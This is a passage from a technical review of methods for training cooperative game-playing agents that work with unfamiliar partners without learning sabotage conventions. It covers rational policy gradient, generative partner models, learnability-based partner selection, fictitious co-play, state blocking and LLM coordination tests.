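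| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The ordinary attack reduces every victim's score to zero by never collecting a coin, so it is useless for telling robust agents from brittle ones. Two of the unconstrained training methods, AT and AD, also produced victims that scored zero with every partner in the table, apparently because sabotage by their training partners had kept them from learning the task at all.

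Adding the constraint made a large difference to training. The AT-RPG victim scored at least 0.72 under both rational attacks, and the PAIRED-RPG victim at least 0.84. The self-play agent did better than both in training but fell to 0.16 under the regret attack.

AD-RPG did little better than self-play, scoring 0.25 under the same attack. This is a notable weakness in the method that Lauffer and colleagues recommend for training robust agents. Elsewhere, its agents adapt to unfamiliar partners by watching them, which is much harder when the partner's position is hidden. The result may be less relevant to games in which agents can see each other, but it shows that members of a population trained for diversity can still be vulnerable to attack.

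The table also raises doubts about AP-RPG as a test of robustness. The self-play agent still scored 0.96 under AP-RPG, although the regret attack had found a partner with whom it scored 0.16. AP-RPG looks for the rational partner that lowers the victim's score the most, so a perfect search would have lowered the score to 0.16 or less. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that AP-RPG finds weaknesses inconsistently, while the regret attack finds them consistently. A high score under either attack shows only that the search failed to find a harmful partner, and a better search might find one.

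A simple calculation suggests that this could apply even to the most robust victims. A victim that collects as many red coins as green ones matches any partner's coin half the time, for an average of 0.5. If the victim knows nothing about its partner, no strategy can guarantee more than that against partners who might collect only red or only green. Scores of 0.84 and 0.85 are well above this, perhaps because the victims could infer something about their partner, for example from the coins that were missing, or because the attacks did not find the most damaging partners.

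### Recovering after a clash

In ordinary STORM, where agents can see each other, Lauffer and colleagues used AD-RPG to train a population with different conventions. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had learned to lead one team towards red coins and the other towards green. Scores within each team kept rising, while the scores of mixed teams dropped but never reached zero.

When players from the two teams met, each first collected a coin of its own team's colour. They then seemed to notice the mismatch and collected a coin of the other colour to recover part of the reward. If a player holds one red coin and one green, the game is equally likely to draw either coin. With a partner who holds only green, the expected reward is then 0.5, up from 0 when the player held only red.

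These agents followed different conventions but did not stick to them regardless of the result, which makes them much better training partners than saboteurs. An ego agent gets a higher reward by adapting to such a partner, so it can learn from the mismatch.

The rationality constraint may be only part of the reason the agents learned to recover from clashes. If a policy and its manipulator never clash, the policy can be a best response to the manipulator no matter what it would do after a clash. In partner-play, however, the agents met members of the other team and earned more when they recovered. Lauffer and colleagues' results for STORM come from the full algorithm, so they don't show how much of the recovery came from partner-play.

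In the STORM variant with the penalty corner, CoMeDi agents went to the corner on purpose when they met members of another team. AD-RPG agents avoided it in both self-play and cross-play, as one would expect of agents that never gain by lowering the shared reward.

### Costs and open problems

Every manipulator is another agent to train, and its gradient has to pass through other agents' learning steps. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as training without it, because it doubled the number of agents. AD-RPG took about three times as long again. The extra training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of learning agents and doesn't depend on the size of the game.

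The gradients are also noisy. Lauffer and colleagues needed large batches of games to keep training stable, and often had to give the manipulators a much higher learning rate than the base agents (eighty times as high in STORM). They avoided PPO, the standard algorithm that Wang and colleagues use for their agents, because its limits on the size of policy changes might interfere with the manipulators' gradients.

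Lee and colleagues explain why longer look-ahead can make this worse. Each learning step can amplify small changes in the one before it, so a gradient that passes through many steps may explode, and the problem grows when several agents learn at once. Their method adds random noise to an agent's updates and reinforces the changes that lead to higher returns later, without differentiating through the learning process. They test it on small matrix games and a coin-collecting game. Lauffer and colleagues had already suggested that shaping methods without higher-order gradients could reduce the computation RPG needs.

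There is no proof that RPG converges to rational policies. An adversary may never reach a best response to a manipulator that keeps changing, and a policy that is still learning can fail for reasons unrelated to a convention. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only two-player games with small neural networks, and Hanabi only with reduced decks.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits adversaries in another way, by penalising an imagined adversary for departing from the actual partner's behaviour. The penalty is infinite for any action the partner never takes, so this adversary can exaggerate the partner's habits but can't introduce a new convention the way a manipulator can.

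Wang and colleagues object to the rationality constraint itself. They argue that a teammate can be a best response to some partner when play begins at the start of the game and still sabotage its team in positions that this partner never reaches.

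## Third view: limit which partners the adversary can supply

Rational policy gradient changes how an adversary learns. Other researchers keep the adversary's objective but let it choose only partners worth training with.

In the lever game with the jamming lever, suppose the adversary can't train its own partner and has to choose between two finished ones, a left-puller and a right-puller. If the ego agent always pulls left, the adversary picks the right-puller, which exposes the weakness. The adversary can't jam the machine, because neither partner pulls the jamming lever. The partners also don't learn during the search, so they can't develop a handshake that excludes the ego agent.

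*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) limits the adversary to setting the probability of meeting each partner. The ego agent learns to do well under the least favourable probabilities. On tasks that included cooking games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, agents trained this way were more robust than those trained by self-play, fictitious play or best-response learning.

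The protection depends on which partners are available. If one of them always jams the machine, an adversary that minimises the return will pick it every time. According to *PopGen* (2026), which presents a method for generating partner populations, incoherent partners can waste training time and also teach an agent to compensate in ways that are useless or even harmful with a realistic partner. An agent that has trained with a cook who never fetches plates might learn to fetch them all itself, and then get in the way of a cook who does fetch them.

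### Searching a model of cooperative play

A designer can only collect so many finished partners. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, let the adversary search a generative model that can produce many more. Their method, GOAT, works as follows:

1. Train a population of cooperative agents without an adversary, and record 100,000 games between pairs of them.
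2. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. One half of this network, the encoder, compresses a game into 16 numbers. The other half, the decoder, predicts a player's next action from those numbers and the game so far.
3. Freeze the decoder. Any 16 numbers now define a complete policy.
4. Let the adversary choose the numbers, and let the resulting partner play with itself and with the ego agent.
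5. Train the adversary to widen the gap between the two scores and the ego agent to narrow it. Then return to step 4.

If z is the adversary's choice and π_z is the partner that the decoder produces from it, the objective is

minimise over π_ego: max over the adversary of E[J(π_z, π_z) − J(π_z, π_ego)]

This estimates regret, using the partner's self-play score in place of its best response's return. The estimate can be too low. In the task where two agents must fetch different objects, a partner that always fetches the first object scores 0 with itself. If the ego agent also always fetches the first object, the estimated regret is 0, although another ego agent could succeed every time. GOAT's adversary therefore has no incentive to choose this partner, even though it would be useful for training.

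Chaudhary and colleagues describe the frozen model as incapable of self-sabotage, but their own experiments suggest that it can still supply useless partners. When they trained the adversary to minimise the return instead of maximising regret, it mostly stayed in one region of the model. One partner it found there stood still in a corner, which is about as useless to the ego agent as blocking the plate dispenser. The adversary gains nothing from such a partner under the regret objective, because a cook who stands still also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself. The ego agent trained with the regret objective did better with a model of human play than the one trained with an adversary that minimised the return.

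Regret wouldn't exclude a partner that uses a handshake, since such a partner scores well with itself. The main safeguard against handshakes is that the recordings come from agents trained with a reward for varied behaviour and no reward for hurting each other. If those agents had sabotaged strangers, the decoder could have learned to imitate the sabotage.

In simulated kitchens, GOAT scored higher than four other methods when paired with the model of human play, and it improved faster during training. Its adversary concentrated on one region of the generative model for a while, then moved to another, presumably because the ego agent had adapted.

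Chaudhary and colleagues then recruited 40 people online. Each played six rounds of Overcooked, one with each of six agents, in random order. The most useful comparison is with GAMMA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of generative model but picks partners from it at random. In Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where players can make soup from onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, which has only one kind of soup, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's (p = 0.349). Chaudhary and colleagues think both agents were close to the best possible score there.

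The result from Multi-Strategy Counter is encouraging, but its reported significance is not credible. The p-value for the comparison with CoMeDi is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which a study with about 40 rounds per agent could hardly produce. The test probably treated many observations from the same round as independent.

### Choosing partners whose results vary

Practical estimates of regret can go wrong in other ways. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that choose training environments by estimated regret. It reports that the estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spent a significant part of their training on environments they had already mastered.

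Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, called learnability. If p is the agent's success rate, then

learnability = p(1 − p)

This score is the variance of the results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A saboteur that ruins every game has p = 0 and a partner with whom the agent always succeeds has p = 1, so both score 0. The score changes with p at a rate of 1 − 2p, so it peaks at p = ½, where it is 0.25.

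Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, apply this idea to partners. Because Overcooked scores aren't simply successes or failures, they measure learnability by the variance of the return. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* also extends learnability this way, but gives less weight to environments far from the average. Ruhdorfer and colleagues leave out that correction because they want to prepare the agent for the best and worst partners too.

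Their method, UPD, has no stored population and no adversary network. It makes each partner by mixing the current ego agent with a policy that acts at random:

π_partner = ε π_random + (1 − ε) π_ego

UPD draws a new ε between 0 and 1 for each partner. Some of the random policies also have a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left. Each candidate plays ten test games with the ego agent, which then trains with the candidates whose results varied most. UPD replaces these partners with a new selection at regular intervals.

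Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested the trained agents with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens. These partners included agents trained to be incompatible with each other, planners modelled on people, scripted cooks that did only part of the work, and partners that moved at random or stood still.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 45.2 |
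| Population trained for varied behaviour | 67.8 |
| E3T, an earlier method with a fixed ε | 76.8 |
| UPD without preferred actions | 85.6 |
| UPD without the learnability score | 90.0 |
| UPD | 94.4 |

Most of UPD's advantage remains when it picks partners at random. The learnability score adds 4.4 points, and about four fifths of that comes from Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen where each cook can work alone. The score adds only 0.3 points in Coordination Ring and nothing in Counter Circuit. These results support UPD's way of generating partners much more strongly than its way of selecting them.

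Twelve people also played with UPD and three of the other agents in three kitchens, for 144 games in total. UPD earned significantly higher returns than the others and received the best overall ratings. Two of the other methods swapped ranks when tested with people instead of artificial partners, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues caution against relying on artificial partners alone. The later conference version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* adds tests in Level-Based Foraging, where UPD also performed strongly.

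High variance doesn't always mean the agent has something to learn. In the lever game, a partner that flips a coin gets the highest possible learnability score, yet every policy does equally well with it. A right-puller paired with an ego agent that always pulls left scores 0, the same as a saboteur, even though the ego agent hasn't learned the convention of pulling right. If the ego agent pulls right in 5% of games, the right-puller's score is still only 0.0475.

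The score can also favour a teammate that uses a handshake. In the five-round H, T and S game, suppose the ego agent picks H or T at random in the first round and then copies its partner. With a teammate that always plays T, it earns 5 or 4 points, a variance of 0.25. With the teammate that plays T but switches to S after a mismatch, it earns 5 or −1, a variance of 9. Selection by variance would therefore pick the saboteur if both teammates were available. UPD avoids most of this risk because its generator adds only random actions and simple preferences to the ego agent's own behaviour, which are unlikely to produce deliberate punishment.

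Ruhdorfer and colleagues also use UPD to choose partners and kitchens together. They divide the variance by the square of the average return because some kitchens offer more points than others. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the new score is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of success. The score is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 9 when it succeeds once in ten games, so it no longer favours intermediate difficulty. The combined method still did better than choosing both at random in their tests on unfamiliar kitchens and partners, averaging 58.9 compared with 49.9.

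### Regret that no policy can remove

A designer can also use regret to choose partners from an existing population, as Erlebach and Cook (2024) do in *RACCOON*. But choosing by regret can hinder training even when regret is measured exactly.

Suppose partners in a single round of the lever game wear hats. Two partners wear red hats. One of them always pulls left and the other always pulls right, and the ego agent can't tell them apart. A third partner wears a blue hat and always pulls left. The ego agent pulls each lever half the time when it sees a red hat, and pulls left 70% of the time when it sees a blue one.

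| Partner | Current regret | Can training lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Red hat, pulls left | 0.5 | Only by raising the regret with the other red hat |
| Red hat, pulls right | 0.5 | Only by raising the regret with the other red hat |
| Blue hat, pulls left | 0.3 | Yes, to 0 |

The regrets for the two red hats always add up to 1, so no policy can lower both below 0.5. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing red hats, and the ego agent never practises with the blue one. Learnability is also higher for the red hats in this example, at 0.25 compared with 0.21 for the blue. UPD trains on many high-scoring partners at once, which should lessen the problem.

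*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem regret stagnation and solves it in stages. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, the algorithm sets aside the environments that produce this regret and requires the agent to perform exactly as before in them. The adversary may then choose only from the remaining environments. In the example, the ego agent keeps its equal mixture for red hats and learns to always pull left for the blue one.

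Beukman and colleagues prove that a new stage never raises the highest regret among the remaining environments. Their theory also covers fixed partners, because a partner that doesn't learn is part of the ego agent's environment.

### Keeping the adversary close to the real partner

The penalised adversary that Qu and colleagues use only alters the behaviour of the partner already in training, so they don't need a population. With π′ as the imagined partner, the ego agent's score is

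U_τ(π_ego, π_partner) = min over π′ of [ U(π_ego, π′) + (1/τ) KL(π′, π_partner) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the imagined partner's action probabilities are from the real ones. The number τ sets the ego agent's aversion to risk. When τ is near zero, the imagined partner behaves like the real one. As τ grows, the adversary can make the partner's most harmful actions more likely.

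The minimum has a simple solution when there is only one move. The adversary multiplies the real probability of each action by e^(−τ × payoff) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the ego agent always pulls left, and its partner is still exploring and sometimes pulls right or jams the machine:

| Partner's action | Payoff | Real probability | Imagined, τ = 1 | Imagined, τ = 2 | Imagined, τ = 5 |
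|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 89% | 72% | 41% | 0.4% |
| Right | 0 | 10% | 22% | 34% | 6% |
| Jam | −1 | 1% | 6% | 25% | 93% |

With τ = 1, the ego agent prepares for a partner that pulls right more often than the real one, which is useful. With τ = 5, the imagined partner almost always takes an action that the real partner takes once in a hundred games. The penalty limits how much the adversary can change but does not separate conventions from sabotage, so the designer has to choose τ carefully.

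Qu and colleagues' theory addresses a different failure, free-riding, in which one player leaves the work to the other. They study games in which players share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target. If neither is averse to risk, each supplies a third of the necessary force at equilibrium, so the object stops short. Each supplies more as risk aversion increases. They also prove that, in a class of two-player games, enough risk aversion rules out any given degree of free-riding, because a player who does little work has the most to lose if its partner stops.

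These theorems help explain why an agent trained this way might cope better with a weak partner, but they don't show that the method prevents sabotage in common-payoff games, where effort has no private cost. Qu and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the method led to more reliable cooperation with unfamiliar partners than standard independent training did.

### Recovering useful behaviour from saboteurs

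A designer can also train an incompatible population first and correct its flaws afterwards. A year after proposing to train teams to be incompatible, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argued in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024) that good training partners should be specialists as well as diverse.

Two populations in the lever game show the distinction. The first has a left-puller and a right-puller. The second has two partners that flip a coin. Both populations pull left half the time overall, so they look equally diverse. But in the first, knowing which partner is playing tells an observer which lever it will pull, and in the second it tells the observer nothing. Charakorn and colleagues capture the difference with mutual information. If X is some feature of a game, such as the lever pulled, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

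I(X; partner) = H(X) − H(X | partner)

The first term measures the population's diversity, and the second is small when each partner is a specialist. The information is 1 bit for the two specialists and 0 for the coin-flippers. Over several rounds, an ego agent can learn to recognise and copy a specialist, but it can't predict what a coin-flipper will do.

*Diversity Is Not All You Need* reports that minimising cross-play produces partners that are diverse and specialised but overfit, meaning they depend too heavily on the partners they trained with. Mixed-play reduces the overfitting but may also weaken the specialisation. For example, some of CoMeDi's agents copied an earlier convention.

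Charakorn and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning and supervised learning to transfer the specialised behaviour to new partners without the overfitting. The H, T and S game shows why this could work. When the team that punishes mismatches plays with itself, both players pick T five times. A copy trained on recordings of those games would get examples of the convention but none of the punishment.

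Ego agents trained with the new partners were more robust than those trained with the originals. This is evidence that a population can contain real conventions alongside sabotage, as the mixed results in Hanabi had suggested. However, the reinforcement-learning version, SpecTRL, is meant for populations that are already diverse and specialised, so it can't supply a convention that the first stage did not produce.

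### Conventions outside the set

Limiting the adversary's choices also limits what the ego agent learns to handle. For example, a cook who lays out all the plates before making any soup may be rare but sensible. If no partner in the set does this, the adversary can't expose the ego agent's inability to work with such a cook.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) offers a way to judge what a set of training partners is missing. A minimum coverage set is the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate. In the two-lever game, it consists of "always left" and "always right". A thousand partners that all prefer left would teach the ego agent only "always left", even if they hesitated by different amounts. In a large game, researchers can only estimate the coverage set, so they can't easily check whether a generative model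 or a filter has left something out.

Chaudhary and colleagues answer that a generative model can combine or interpolate between the strategies in its training data. But interpolating between a left-puller and a right-puller produces a partner that picks a side at random, not a new convention. In their own small test, they trained the model on four policies from a matrix game and it reproduced only those four, which also suggests that it stays close to its data. This result is more reassuring about sabotage than about missing conventions. They acknowledge that GOAT depends heavily on having enough data, and recommend it for fields where data is plentiful.

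UPD needs less data but produces a narrower range of partners. Once the ego agent has learned to circle a kitchen clockwise, mixing its policy with random moves is unlikely to produce a partner that competently circles anticlockwise. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that the selected partners first favoured one direction and later switched to the other. They suggest that the switch made results more variable by violating the ego agent's expectations. The method can therefore challenge a habit, though a preference for moving left is much simpler than a complete strategy for running a kitchen.

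Ruhdorfer and colleagues accept this limit and say that UPD mainly varies partners' competence and simple action preferences. They propose generators whose partners could have different goals and intentions. Such a generator might well produce the cook who lays out the plates first. But it could also produce one who blocks the kitchen after a failed handshake, and the variance score would favour the second cook.

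## Fourth view: get diversity without an adversary

Most of the remedies so far reward some part of the training system when the ego agent does badly, then limit what that part can do. If the designer sets those limits poorly, for example by choosing the wrong weight on cross-play or the wrong set of permitted partners, the method allows sabotage again. In another group of methods, no part of the system is rewarded for the ego agent's failures, and partners vary because of other sources, such as random seeds, changing kitchens or human reaction times.

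The H, T and S game shows why this removes the incentive to sabotage. Training on regret favoured a teammate that answers any mismatch with S, the action that loses both players a point and ends the game. Suppose instead that two copies of a teammate train together on the ordinary reward. Early on they often mismatch, and picking S after a mismatch loses them a point and whatever they could have earned in the remaining rounds, so training makes S less likely. Once they settle on T, they stop mismatching, so training no longer affects how they would respond to a mismatch. Such a teammate may still play badly with a stranger, but training never rewarded it for sabotaging one.

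It also passes Wang and colleagues' test for sabotage. Its objective leaves out the ego agent, so a partner trained on it can't gain by becoming incompetent in positions it reaches with that agent. The designer therefore doesn't need to estimate the best response, use a manipulator or hide who is playing.

### Seeds, skill levels and randomness

Fictitious co-play is the best-known method of this kind. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play on Overcooked, varying only the random seed. They kept three copies of each agent: one untrained, one at half its final reward, and one fully trained. Saving the earlier copies required no extra training. The ego agent then trained with all 96 partners, which no longer learned, so it had to do all the adapting.

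Strouse and colleagues also trained versions without the earlier copies. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | Finished and earlier copies | Finished copies only | Finished copies with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Partners that differed only in their random seeds did not make a good training population. An ego agent that has trained only with experts can probably rely on them to do their half of the work, and it fails when a new partner doesn't. Varying the partners' neural networks helped only when the population didn't include the earlier copies. The last row is the least surprising, because the ego agent in the first column had already played with untrained agents during training.

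Like a saboteur, an untrained cook delivers hardly any soup. But it wanders around instead of blocking the plate dispenser, so in many kitchens the ego agent can still learn to cook alone.

In a study with 114 people, the fictitious co-play agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, by joint training in a population, or with a model of human play, and participants preferred it. This was strong evidence in 2021 that an agent can learn to work with people without an adversary or recordings of human play.

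*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a direct reward for variety. Each agent in the population trains for the game's reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy:

bonus = α H(π̄), where π̄ = (π₁ + … + πₙ) / n

In the lever game, a left-puller and a right-puller earn a bonus of one bit without either losing anything in self-play, while two left-pullers earn no bonus. The bonus also makes the jamming lever slightly attractive, since any new action raises the entropy. But an agent that occasionally jams the machine for this reason is adding noise rather than sabotaging strangers, because it jams just as often with its own partner.

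### Practising with difficult partners

An ego agent that trains on its average score over a population can neglect the unusual members. Suppose it plays five rounds of the lever game with a partner drawn from nine left-pullers and one right-puller. Always pulling left earns 4.5 points on average. Pulling left first and then copying the partner earns 4.9, so learning to copy adds only 0.4 points. If the right-puller appeared in half of the games, copying would add 2 points.

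Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, call an agent's inability to work with some members of its own population cooperative incompatibility. Their framework, COLE, repeats four steps:

1. Let the strategies in the population play with each other and record the scores as a graph, with one node per strategy.
2. Calculate a mixture that gives more weight to the strategies with which the population cooperates badly.
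3. Train a new strategy to do well with that mixture and with itself.
4. Add the new strategy to the population.

The graph also gives a measure of progress, using an arrow from each strategy to the partner with which it scores highest. If the population consists of a left-puller, a right-puller and a player that guesses left and then copies, both lever-pullers score higher with the copier than with each other, so both arrows lead to it. COLE aims for a strategy that is the preferred partner of every other strategy in this sense. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), an extended account of the framework, proves that the procedure converges to a local version of this goal even if each new strategy only has to rank among the k most preferred.

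COLE looks for weaknesses, as an adversary would, but every strategy in its population learned to cooperate and none gains when another fails. Li and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods in Overcooked with partners of different skill levels. However, COLE searches only its own population. If every strategy there pulls left, they all cooperate perfectly with each other and COLE has no difficult partner to select.

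Practising with difficult partners can also waste training time, even if nobody made them difficult on purpose. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent that trains with partners from a generative model and meets the low-scoring ones more often. The agent scored higher than two alternatives in a study with 119 people. But in the paper's version of Forced Coordination, where neither cook can work alone, it did worse with unfamiliar artificial partners than an agent trained directly on the original population. The paper attributes this partly to the selection rule, which favoured unskilled partners from whom the agent learned little.

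### Many kitchens, one partner

Self-play can supply the variety itself if the environment changes from game to game. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train a single agent with a copy of itself on a large range of tasks m:

maximise over π: E[J_m(π, π)], with m drawn from the range of tasks

They first tried this in a small grid game. Two players start on opposite sides and have to stand on different green squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and each step with both players in place earns 3. If the layout never changes, a self-play team can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down". If the starting points and green squares move in every game, that rule no longer works reliably, so the agent has to learn a more general one, such as taking the square its partner is not heading for.

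Jha and colleagues then paired separately trained agents in the original layout. The agents trained on moving squares had never seen this layout, but they achieved 0.931 of the maximum score. A player that responded perfectly to its partner would achieve 0.955, because it would lose 1 point on each of three steps and gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97. Agents trained by ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play did significantly worse, even though they had trained on that layout.

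Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, then places the pots, plates and onions at random where the cooks can reach them. This rule keeps every kitchen solvable, so regret isn't needed to rule out impossible ones. People rated the resulting agent as more cooperative than any other agent in the study. It also scored higher when playing with people than the population-trained agents did.

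Changing the kitchen breaks only the conventions that depend on the kitchen. Two cooks could still agree to circle clockwise everywhere. The generator also rotates its kitchens at random, but the rule would survive this because a clockwise path stays clockwise when rotated. Mirroring the kitchens would disturb the rule, because a mirrored clockwise path runs counterclockwise.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect without building new kitchens. They give partners a reason to avoid certain states of the game, such as standing on a particular square:

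partner's reward = game reward − α, if the next state is a blocked one

In practice, the penalty is smoother and grows as the partner approaches the blocked state. The partner trains with a copy of itself, and both are given the blocked states. For instance, blocking a square in the upper corridor produces a partner that takes the lower one. The ego agent trains for the ordinary reward, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners. It is not given the partner's blocked states.

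The penalty is an extra objective that works against the game's own reward, so a partner that makes a detour fits Lauffer and colleagues' broad definition of self-sabotage. A detour does little harm. But if the blocked square is the one in front of the plates, the partner will avoid fetching plates, and the ego agent may again be training with a useless cook. Kang and colleagues therefore measure how much blocking a state s̃ lowers the expected return, and choose states with probability

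P(s̃) ∝ e^(−β × loss)

β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so at first all states are blocked equally often. By the end, states where blocking lowers the score by 2 points are blocked about one seventh as often as states where blocking doesn't affect the score.

Their tests show that this precaution matters. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, separately trained agents scored 168.0 together. The score fell to 119.2 when Kang and colleagues blocked all states equally often throughout training, and to 38.3 when no partners avoided blocked states.

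State blocking did especially well in a game where four agents must reach four different squares, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own teammates and 77 when teams were mixed, whereas agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957. In a study with 40 people, state blocking produced the highest scores in all five standard kitchens. However, Kang and colleagues tuned the method's settings separately for each environment, so a new task might require tuning again.

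### Partners modelled on people

Random seeds and blocked squares produce variety without regard to how people play. *PopGen* starts with a language model's descriptions of possible players, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot. The model writes more descriptions than necessary and selects the best. It then turns each description into a Python program that plays the game, and checks screenshots of recorded games to see whether the program behaves as described. If it doesn't, a second model gives advice and the first one revises the program.

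The ego agents in *PopGen* trained with these programs and then played with scripted partners they had never met. In Overcooked, the fictitious co-play population consisted mainly of cooks who fetched onions, so the ego agent trained with it never put onions in the pot and scored 0 in every run with its least suitable test partner. The ego agent trained with the programs divided its work almost evenly between four subtasks and averaged 31.2 with its least suitable partner. The standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, so this result was very unreliable.

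A few different programs were enough. With only one or two, every ego agent failed completely with at least one test partner, and average scores stopped improving noticeably beyond four. But Overcooked has few subtasks to divide, so a larger game would probably need more programs. The tests included no human players.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives simulated partners some of the physical limits of people. The game is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Each partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds on average to process what it observes, another 60 to 80 to press a key, and 120 to 150 to recover afterward. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The exact limits differ from partner to partner. Each partner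 learns to land the craft alone, so it can't develop a handshake with a teammate.

Simmons and colleagues compared the partners with 20 people who played alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited agents 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. Across 22 features of play, the distance from the human players was 4.12 for the limited agents and 7.41 for the ordinary ones. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The limits therefore make the agents play more like people, but a clear difference remains.

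The benefit for the ego agent is less clear. An agent trained with the limited partners did about as well as agents trained by fictitious co-play or with another population when the test partners came from training methods new to both agents being compared. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people to test whether training with human-like partners helps an agent work with real people.

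### Partners that can adapt

In most populations, each partner sticks to one convention, so the ego agent learns to follow. Suppose a pair scores 1 when both pull left and 0.7 when both pull right. If a partner starts on the right, an ego agent trained only with inflexible partners will copy it for the rest of the game, even if the partner would have switched to left.

Over twenty rounds, it can be worth testing whether the partner will follow. If the ego agent pulls left in the second round, it loses 0.7 points. If the partner follows from the third round on, the pair gains 0.3 points in each of the remaining 18 rounds, or 5.4 in total. The test raises the average score if at least 13% of partners will follow.

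Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, teach this behaviour by changing the training partners. They first train a population by self-play and group its agents into conventions according to which ones score well together. They then train a second set of partners, each of which learns to work with several conventions but not all. The ego agent trains with both sets for the ordinary reward, so it has to find out which partners will switch conventions and to which ones.

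When some conventions were better than others, the ego agent earned 10 to 50% more with adaptable partners than agents trained by other methods. With inflexible partners, it earned up to 5% less because it spent three to six rounds testing them, while most other agents settled within one to three.

The biggest difference came in a manufacturing game where two players choose a sequence of tools. Agents trained by other methods often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit. Sriraman and colleagues tested small sets of known conventions. Under their method, the ego agent can't learn about a convention missing from the first population.

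### Language models without coordination training

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models that were given a written description of the games but no special training for them. In their main example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

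A pair that agrees on what the light means scores 10. If Bob is equally likely to read it either way, using the light earns 0 on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. The instructions explained cross-play and asked for a high score in it. Gemini 3 Pro still switched the light on for a cat, and in one recorded game GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog. Each model's reasoning described its own reading as the usual or natural one.

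Changing the wording of the game also changed the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. In other tests, the models wrote complete programs for both players. These programs often relied on alphabetical order, which can fail if the agents read descriptions in different languages. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

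GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of nine simple games. Instructing all the players to avoid any convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one reduced failures in five games for GPT-5.2 and six for Grok. But the instruction also made the models choose the safe option in games where they could have worked out a convention while playing. Newer models are not reliably better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

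No one had rewarded these models for making a partner fail. Removing that reward prevents deliberate sabotage, but agents can still choose incompatible conventions.

### Rare conventions and realistic partners

None of these methods searches all possible partners for the one that would expose the ego agent's worst weakness, so whether the population includes that partner depends on luck or on the designer. In the game with four squares, if self-play were equally likely to produce each of the 24 conventions, 32 training runs would find about 18 of them. Finding all 24 would take about 91 runs on average.

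Real training runs also favour conventions that are easy to find. In Sarkar and colleagues' Blind Bandits game, penalising cross-play reliably found the rare convention, whereas rewarding agents for acting differently almost never did. This is the clearest evidence that an adversarial objective can find conventions that undirected variety misses.

A language model could describe a rare convention directly, but only if its instructions or training data suggest it. *PopGen* leaves the generation of partners that target the ego agent's current weaknesses to future work. Such partners would improve coverage, but a request for a cook with whom the ego agent fails could also produce one who sabotages the team by blocking the plates.

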